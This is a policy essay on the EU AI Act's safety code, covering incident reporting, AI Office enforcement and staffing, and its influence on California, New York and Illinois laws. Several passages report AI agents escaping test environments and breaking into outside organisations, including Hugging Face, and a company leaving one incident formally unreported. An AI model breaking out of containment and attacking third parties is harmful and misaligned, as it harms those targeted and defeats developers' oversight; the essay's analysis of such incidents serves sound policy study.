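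OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters had established that its leaders knew about it weeks earlier, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. The report was probably late if the code's 15-day limit applied and OpenAI filed it when it confirmed the incident, but voluntary if no limit applied. The Commission won't give the filing date, so outsiders can't tell which.

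The first draft's rule on near misses would have made this simpler, since thousands of agents coordinating on a stranger's website without doing measurable damage is a good example of a near miss. But even a strict reporting rule would not have helped at first, because OpenAI's monitoring missed the activity and outside researchers found it.

OpenAI seems to decide case by case what to report. It reported two cases, but a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that it did not formally report the third. One would expect this when the law leaves the reporting threshold vague.

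Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and it was still unresolved whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

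These cases tested prevention as well as reporting. The code requires signatories to protect against models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. But a company can secure its model's parameters well and still fail to stop an agent from reaching the internet and attacking somebody else. The chapter's general duty to keep risks acceptable does cover loss of control during development, but it did not lead OpenAI or Anthropic to build test environments that contained their agents.

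### Campos's 75%

In August 2025, Campos was asked what effects he expected by mid-2026. His rough guess was that about 75% of the commitments, perhaps more, "would have to be fulfilled" by then. He was talking about what the AI Office would demand, and on that reading the forecast is nearly true by definition, because the Commission's year of leniency ended on 2 August 2026 and all ten commitments were due in full from then on.

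The scores below are rough judgements of how many of its commitments OpenAI had met. They are based on its public documents and its conduct up to autumn 2026, which gives the company a few extra months.

| Commitment | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Published, with a yearly review | Yes |
| 2. Identifying risks | Covers all four and describes a process for finding them | Yes |
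| 3. Analysing risks | Estimates for three of the four; outside testing optional | Partly |
| 4. Deciding what is acceptable | No release above the accepted level, but no tiers for manipulation | Partly |
| 5. Safeguards | Matched to what the model can do, with monitoring after release | Yes, on paper |
| 6. Security | Controls on parameters and insiders, but agents got out of a test | Partly |
| 7. Model reports | Promised, but only the AI Office sees them in full | Unknown |
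| 8. Responsibility | Oversight by the Irish board; other roles less clear | Partly |
| 9. Serious incidents | Two reports and one omission | Partly |
| 10. Records and publication | Public summary of the framework, and system cards | Yes |

OpenAI had clearly met four of the ten. Counting each partial case as half gives 6.5 out of the nine that outsiders can judge, or 72%, almost exactly Campos's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since a stricter reader could mark the safeguards as partial and a more generous one could accept the Irish board as enough. Most of the evidence is also OpenAI's own description of what it does, and an auditor with access to the company might score it higher or lower. The result for one company also can't be generalised to all the signatories.

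Security was the one exception to Campos's forecast. He doubted that companies would be ready on it by mid-2026, because protecting a model against their own employees takes so much work. He seems to have been right to single it out. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the AI Office would probably begin with priority issues common to all providers, and gave safety and security as the example.

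## Enforcement and political support for the rules

Until August 2026, a company that ignored part of the safety chapter risked little more than bad publicity. The duties were law, but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine anyone. It now can, and the chapter's value depends heavily on whether it does. Because each company sets its own limit of acceptable risk, a passive regulator would leave companies to judge their own compliance, while a strict one could make them lower their limits by rejecting weak justifications.

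The AI Office has the legal powers it needs. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff who can read a model report critically, or whether politicians would support it in a dispute with a large American company.

### Dates, powers and the size of the fine

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies replace their best models every few months, so this extra time matters little for the most advanced models.

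Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how a case can escalate. The AI Office starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider with inadequate safeguards can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

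Critics can fairly call the maximum fine small, since 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales. Suppose a company with sales of €10 billion a year expects a new model to add €3 billion a year, half of it profit. Waiting two months to improve the safeguards would cost it €250 million in profit. The maximum fine is €300 million, so the company should wait if it is sure of being caught and fined in full. If it thinks the chance of that is one in ten, the expected fine is €30 million and launching at once is far more profitable.

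Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than a fine. If a company has €10 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, and half of its EU sales are profit, a year's exclusion would cost it €1 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. But European businesses and public bodies would also lose the product, so companies may doubt that the Commission would go that far. Fines alone are probably too small to deter a company in a close race, so deterrence also depends on the threat of exclusion, which the Commission would be reluctant to carry out.

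Lawmakers could have set the cap higher. The maximum fine for practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, is 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because the commissioner discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August.

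In that interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
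- how they monitor a model's use after release

Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, so most of the companies contacted in this first use of the powers were asked about copyright.

Sources disagree on whether companies had to answer the AI Office's requests for information. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after a second request. A company could therefore have ignored the first request and lost only the regulator's goodwill.

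The questions about outside evaluators are good news for the safety organisations, because the rule requiring outside evaluation is the one they have the best claim to have influenced. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). That requirement comes from the code, not from Article 55 of the Act. She may have been speaking loosely, but if the AI Office reads the Act the same way, the rule will also apply to companies that never signed the code, and OpenAI will find it harder to treat outside testing as optional.

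In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The topics Virkkunen listed were the same as in August, so she was probably talking about the same letters. Some outlets overstated the news as the start of an investigation, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission sent its specific questions about incidents only on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

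By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a fine or a corrective order against any provider of a general-purpose model. In August 2025, Campos suggested that a company that refused to sign the code could face a fine within a year to eighteen months, that is, between August 2026 and February 2027. The early end was never realistic, because the AI Office gained the power to fine only in August 2026. A fine by February 2027 is still legally possible but looks very unlikely, since the AI Office was still analysing answers in November.

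He was also thinking of companies that refuse to sign, the best known of which is Meta. The Commission has publicly named only two companies that it sent safety questions to, and both are signatories whose models broke into other organisations' systems. So far, refusing to sign has carried no visible penalty. If that continues, companies will have less reason to sign the next version of the code or to stay with this one.

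### The dispute over testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish anyone for the summer's break-ins, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which the lawyer Barry Scannell said, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it a stretch to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one that a company has put into service.

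An unnamed Commission official read the rules differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce them during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption also doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet, although nobody at OpenAI had intended that.

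If a court agreed with Scannell, the AI Office would have little power over an unreleased model until its developer chose to sell it, and better drafting of the code could not have changed that.

### Fewer than forty people

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. Its AI safety team has 38 people and its regulation and compliance team has 34, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other reports put the number of staff who deal with the most advanced models at 35 to about 40. If there are ten providers of such models, the safety team has fewer than four people per provider to cover four risks, security and incident reports.

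Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the job will probably take more than 150 people and that EU pay scales are slowing recruitment. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

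The AI Office may get more staff, but not immediately. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some of the new staff may never work on frontier models, because the Office also has new duties. It now oversees AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Since 2 December it has also shared enforcement of a new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

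At the rates used earlier to cost the advocates' own work, a team of 38 would cost between €4 million and €8 million a year. The AI Office also buys outside expertise through its €9.08 million evaluation tender. But evaluators can't do much without access to the models, and The Next Web reported that in the months before August, the Office and its evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office now has the legal power to demand access. How quickly it gets access to the next such model will be a better measure of its strength than the number of letters it sends.

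### People from the safety field

The advocates may have gained partly from the people who help enforce the rules, and not only from the text of the code. The clearest example is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities. Under the Act, the panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Office can use its powers in response.

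Yoshua Bengio, one of the safety chapter's lead authors, sits on the panel. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both come from AI safety, the field whose staff worked on the code. Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent much of his career on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, and Moës was executive director of The Future Society while the code was being drafted.

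When the panel met Virkkunen on 9 October, its members warned that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. Four weeks later, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had. The panel's warning may have prompted this request, but members of the European Parliament and journalists were asking similar questions, so the panel may only have encouraged officials to do something they already wanted to do.

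Not all of this is due to the code. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bengio were well known long before it, and the Commission would have needed experts on advanced AI anyway. The link is more plausible for Moës, because his organisation spent years in Brussels working on the Act and then on the code, and officials could see its work. But the panel's members are supposed to act independently, and a former advocate who wants to keep the Commission's trust may be more cautious on the panel than he was outside it.

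The AI Office filled at least one senior post from outside the AI safety field. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

The evaluation tender could be another gain of this kind, because one of its lots covers loss of control, and few organisations outside the safety field have much experience with that subject. It is not established how much of the money went to safety organisations. A contract would pay such a group to check compliance with rules it had helped to write, and would give it access to models it could not otherwise test. It would also make the group depend on the regulator for income, which would make it awkward for the group to criticise the regulator for being too soft.

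### Pressure from Washington and from business

In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose adopting the code as then drafted. The Commission still published the final version in July and found it adequate a few weeks later. Between the letter and publication, the chairs weakened several measures, but there is no public evidence that they did so because of the letter rather than the companies' lobbying.

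On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, 46 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause application of the Act for two years. The pause would have covered the duties on general-purpose models as well as those on high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on time. Mistral signed the code even though its chief executive had asked for the pause.

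American pressure has since shifted to the EU's digital rules in general. In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's competition rules for digital markets. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

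The Google fine shows that the Commission will punish a large American company despite threats of retaliation. But each such fine makes member states somewhat less willing to tolerate retaliation, and they have to weigh support for the next one against trade and defence priorities. A fine for a poorly justified risk threshold would also be harder to explain to voters than one for abusing market power.

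Within Europe, the July break-ins strengthened support for the rules. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Axel Voss, a prominent conservative lawmaker from her party, complained that the Commission's enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). But the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given what it might cost if other countries did not follow (summarised in the same issue of Uuk's newsletter).

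### What the Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, gave businesses part of the pause the chief executives wanted. The dates below come from The Legal 500 and from The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
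| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

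The Omnibus therefore delayed none of the duties that the safety chapter helps companies to meet. It did remove the Commission's option of giving a code general validity across the EU. It also added the ban on sexual images, so it was not purely deregulatory.

Digital-rights groups lost more, because the high-risk rules now start up to sixteen months late. Those rules cover discrimination in hiring, lending and policing, which is close to the groups' main concerns.

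### Whether advocates protected the rules

Safety organisations could claim some credit for keeping the duties on general-purpose models out of the Omnibus. Their best argument is that the code was finished. According to the Omnibus's recitals, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Providers of general-purpose models couldn't cite either reason, since they had the code and a single regulator in Brussels. If the drafting had collapsed in spring 2025, the chief executives' request for a pause would have been much harder to refuse.

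The chairs and the AI Office deserve most of the credit for finishing the code. The advocates supplied comments, which can delay a text as easily as they can help finish it. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had failed, although probably not by August 2025.

Timing also protected the duties. They already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so lawmakers would have had to suspend rules in force instead of postponing future ones. The duties on models with systemic risk also fall on very few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, so European business associations had good reason to focus their lobbying on the high-risk rules. These reasons seem enough to explain why the duties survived, even without lobbying by safety organisations. The organisations therefore probably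 contributed no more to protecting the duties than they did to the text, and may well have contributed less.

AI safety organisations have since turned to enforcement. In July 2026, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office sent its first letters within a month, but the groups' appeal may not have been the reason, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier and few regulators would have ignored that.

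Civil society groups disagree about enforcement priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control just because they make headlines. With so few staff, assigning officials to the safety chapter leaves fewer for other work, so the competition between rights groups and safety organisations that shaped the list of risks continues over how the regulator uses its staff.

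In a November letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, for example about their computing power and test results. Uuk, whose own institute campaigns for the same rules, reports the letter in his newsletter. The request for verification is more useful, because an official who can't check a company's test results has no basis for fining it.

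## Influence on rules outside Europe

The early case for sending people to Brussels relied on European rules spreading abroad. Their spread matters more for catastrophic risk than for most subjects, because most leading AI companies are American and an engineered pandemic wouldn't stop at the EU's border. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for much of the world without negotiating them, because its market is too valuable for companies to ignore.

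The Brussels effect takes two forms, as Crum explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). In the first, companies apply EU rules in every country because running one process is cheaper than running two. In the second, other governments use an EU law as the model for their own. The GDPR spread in both ways. Apple and Google adopted its data protection standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

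### Whether a company can treat Europe separately

The first form requires a large market, a strict regulator and two further conditions. Companies must be largely unable to escape the rules by moving their business elsewhere, which Bradford calls inelasticity. They must also find it impractical or too expensive to run their European business separately from the rest, which she calls non-divisibility.

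Frontier models only partly meet the first condition. A company that sells access over the internet can release a model country by country, so it can exclude Europe or release there later. Meta seems to have tried excluding Europe, through a notice telling people not to deploy its model in the EU. The big American signatories evidently think the European market is worth the trouble, but they could still delay a model's release there.

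If a company launches a model in the United States in March and in the EU in May, the code does not require the full risk assessment until May. By then Americans will have used the model for two months. If it can help someone build a weapon, the assessment will come too late for everyone, including Europeans.

A company's own government can also keep a model out of Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that on 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brussels effect depends on companies being free to sell in Europe. If the US government stops a company from offering a model there, the company doesn't need to meet the EU's conditions for that model.

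The second condition holds for only some parts of the safety chapter. A company normally trains one model and serves it everywhere, so it can't sensibly limit biological risk testing or protection against parameter theft to Europe. A test gives the same result in Texas as in Belgium, and a thief who steals the parameters from a server in California also has the model used in Europe.

Companies can easily keep their EU paperwork and management separate from their operations elsewhere. A company can send its model reports to the AI Office alone, and OpenAI gave its Irish board responsibility for systemic risk "for EU purposes" only. METR (2026) points out that the EU's whistleblower directive gives enforceable rights only to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which leaves out most of the people who build frontier models in San Francisco.

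So the theory predicts that the code will affect testing and security worldwide, and these are among the parts that safety organisations cared about most. But the code adds nothing to tests that a company already ran.

### Evidence from companies

In November 2024, Bertuzzi suggested in *EU's global ambitions for AI Act could depend on code of practice* that the AI Act might have its deepest influence on models rather than on the products built on them. He thought this would depend on whether companies like Meta and Apple found the code more convenient than working out compliance alone, but Meta did not find it more convenient.

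OpenAI's framework is the best evidence so far that companies prefer a single process, because it covers the code and California's law in one document. But OpenAI would have written a similar document if California had acted alone, though it would probably have left out manipulation. Stronger evidence of the Brussels effect would be a company applying a rule found only in the code, such as outside testing before release, to a model it doesn't sell in Europe.

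Supporters have broader data, though it offers little evidence about frontier models. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws on a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most commonly in the United States.

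A company can cite a law without changing anything, and most of the 3,000 companies citing the Act presumably use AI rather than build frontier models. They are citing the Act as a whole, which also covers uses such as AI in recruitment. The article accepts that influence isn't the same as impact, and that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

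### Three American laws

The second form of the effect is easier to check because anyone can compare the texts. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit rules start a year later. The table is based mainly on METR's comparison, with details from CSIS.

| | Safety chapter | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
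|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Company must publish it, with redactions | As in California, with more detail | As in California |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
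| Outside checks | Evaluators test models, with two exceptions | None required; company discloses how far it used them | None required; company discloses how far it used them | Yearly audit of whether the company followed the required procedures |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, as an example of good culture | Legal protection, strongest for staff who manage risk | Removed from the final text | As in California, plus protection for reporting any breach of the law |

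The sources disagree on two of these entries. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for incident reports as 15 days. METR gives 72 hours and is probably right, because it cites the section of the law that sets the deadline and updated its comparison later. METR also treats New York's law as otherwise much like California's, while CSIS reports that lawmakers removed the whistleblower clause from New York's. CSIS is more reliable on that point because it followed the changes to the bill.

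All three states have stricter publication rules than the EU. California can also fine a large company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. But companies still write their own frameworks under California's law, SB 53, a weakness it shares with the EU code's safety chapter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled SB 53, told Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025) that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols".

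The EU code is stricter than California's SB 53 about which incidents to report. Under the code, the theft of a model is reportable even if nobody gets hurt, while under SB 53 it is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it under SB 53.

Illinois and the code require different kinds of outside checks. An auditor in Illinois will check whether the company wrote its framework, followed it and published its reports, but not whether its models are safe. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's findings. Under the code, outsiders test the model but don't check the company's conclusions. A company subject to both sets of rules would face more outside scrutiny than under either alone.

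California protects whistleblowers better than the code does, but not as well as SB 53's supporters wanted. The San Francisco Public Press criticised lawmakers for limiting the new protection to employees in critical safety roles and to extreme dangers. METR says that any employee based in California is also protected when reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, so the gap is narrower than the newspaper suggests and mainly affects people outside those roles who see something dangerous but legal.

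The American laws also cover fewer companies. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's. The count of three is probably too low, because it includes no Anthropic models and Anthropic published a framework to comply with the Californian law.

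### What lawmakers said about Europe

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and the working group was the expert panel he then appointed. The committee officially acknowledged European influence here, but it named the Act and not the code.

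The committee also explained that the three sources were all flexible about which companies the rules cover. The record links this feature of SB 53 to Europe more clearly than any other. The July version of the bill would have let California's attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, much as the Commission can designate extra models under the Act. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* repeats the sentence about inspiration, but by then lawmakers had removed that power, and a state department could only recommend changes to the legislature.

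In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, used the code to argue for their bill. The New York State Senate published their statement of 21 August 2025 as *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025). Opponents had told them that the leading developers couldn't follow such rules. The sponsors called this a lie, pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had now signed the code voluntarily.

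This is the clearest documented influence of the code on American lawmaking, but the argument was for a bill that the legislature had already passed in June, before the Commission published the code. It could still have helped to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul, who hadn't decided whether to sign. She signed in December, but the final version had lost its whistleblower clause, mandatory outside evaluation and a ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonised with California's SB 53, which therefore seems to have influenced the final version more than the code did.

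The New York sponsors openly praised the code and the Californian committee named the Act, so these lawmakers weren't hiding the connection. Other sponsors may borrow from EU rules without saying so, since European regulation is unpopular in much of American politics.

### Common sources

SB 53 and the safety chapter have much in common, but most of it predates both. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protection, a 72-hour limit for incident reports and yearly outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the committee's analyses. Newsom vetoed that bill two months before the chairs published their first draft, so if either side copied, it could as easily have been the chairs as California.

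Wiener announced the main amendments to SB 53 on 9 July 2025, the day before the code came out, so he could have used only its drafts. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, said the amendments drew on the working group's recommendations. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the same in its press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*.

SB 53 and RAISE also drew on company practice. Anthropic wrote to the committee in support of SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. Bores told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that RAISE largely replicated promises companies had made to the Biden administration and at the Seoul summit in 2024. The chairs of the EU code had also used these company practices and promises.

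CSIS concludes that the similarities probably don't come from a Brussels effect. It argues that the frameworks developed together, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order introduced the 10^26 threshold, which the states adopted and which EU negotiators used as a reference point. CSIS also lists people who worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped write the safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the code's transparency group, co-wrote the Californian working group's report.

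In its report, CSIS urges the US government to build on the state laws and not to see them as imported EU rules, so it had a reason to play down Europe's role. Laura Caroli, one of the report's two authors, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, which might give her the opposite incentive. The dates support the report's conclusion in any case.

When the same people work on both texts, it is also harder to say where influence came from. Bommasani could have taken ideas from Brussels to Sacramento, or the other way round. The same applies to safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, which worked on the code and backed SB 53. What its staff learned from one text may have improved their comments on the other, but whatever they achieved by lobbying in California should be credited to that lobbying rather than to their work on the code.

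### Sceptics and the rest of the world

Before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) were confident it would have wide influence through both forms of the effect. Crum, summarising the debate, contrasts them with Engler, who expected some companies to separate their European operations or find ways round the rules. Anderljung later became one of the safety chapter's vice-chairs.

Crum thinks the EU is more likely to be one regulator among several that learn from each other. He argues that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to serve as a finished standard. The same is true of the code's safety chapter. He also doubts that a few large companies will dominate AI as they dominate the internet. His doubt is less convincing for frontier models, because so few companies build them.

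Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that politics has already weakened the EU's passive influence, because governments now want their own models and data centres and compete through subsidies and export controls. A government that wants to build a national AI champion has little reason to copy a competitor's rules.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* makes a different objection. The Act leaves many malicious uses of AI to other European laws or international treaties, so a country that copied only the Act would have large gaps in its rules. Biological weapons, for example, fall under the Act's general provisions on systemic risk. The code weakens this objection because its safety chapter sets out how a company should assess that risk. A foreign government could borrow the chapter without adopting the rest of EU law.

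According to the Elcano Royal Institute, India regards the Act as a source of inspiration, particularly its risk-based approach and central authority. Some civil society groups in South Africa have warned against following European digital rules uncritically. China has its own AI safety framework. These reactions concern the Act in general, so they add little to the case for the code.

### How much of the return is real

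The documented influence is small, consisting of one argument for the RAISE Act based on the code's signatories and two committee analyses that credit the Act. I estimate that the code accounts for between 0 and 5% of what the three American laws require. If advocates caused about 15% of what the safety chapter added, they account for less than 1% of those requirements through the code.

A larger influence is plausible, but it depends on companies. When the code makes a signatory test a model more thoroughly or protect its parameters better, people everywhere benefit because the model is the same everywhere, even if no other government copies the code. This would matter far more than a state law borrowing a clause from the code, but it requires the AI Office to enforce the rules on testing and security, and companies to finish the work before they launch anywhere.

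The evidence contradicts the strongest claim about the code's influence, that it became the template for American frontier AI laws. California's SB 1047 came before the code, New York had passed its bill before the code was final, and the states took their threshold from the federal government. The evidence also contradicts the idea that companies have to accept European rules, since Meta refused to sign the code and told people not to use its model in Europe.

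## Whether Europe deserved more or less policy staff after the US reversal

When the US government turned against AI safety rules, it was nearly too late to hire anyone to work on the code's text. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, between the second and third drafts. An organisation that started recruiting in February would probably not have had a new researcher at work even by May, when the comment period was over. The reversal therefore mattered mainly for the work after drafting, on enforcement and in national capitals.

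For that later work, the evidence supports having modestly more policy staff in Europe, mostly inside the AI Office rather than in advocacy groups. It gives little support for moving people between Washington and Brussels.

### What changed in Washington

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation and asked for an international regime "that fosters AI technology rather than strangles it", as Chatham House quotes him.

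Republicans in Congress and the administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

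Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC denies that a president or an agency can override state law. The pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department against the earlier law.

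The US government moved partly back towards AI oversight in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These majorities are too small to override a veto, so a federal safety law before 2029 still needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

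Anyone deciding where to put staff in March 2025 knew only part of this:

| Question | Known in March 2025 | Known in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will Washington write safety rules? | Trump had revoked Biden's order | No federal safety law, but a voluntary accord and a new Congress |
| Will the states act? | California's governor had vetoed one bill; others were at an early stage | California, New York and Illinois have laws |
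| Will the EU keep its rules? | The duties had a fixed starting date | They began on time, and the Omnibus left them alone |
| Will companies sign the code? | Meta had said no | Most of the leading American developers signed |
| Will Congress change hands? | Midterm elections were due in November 2026 | The Democrats won both houses |

The president's party nearly always loses House seats at the midterms, so a plan that treated Washington as closed until 2029 was already too pessimistic in March 2025, even though nobody could have predicted the 99 to 1 vote or the break-ins of July 2026.

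### Reasons to add people in Europe

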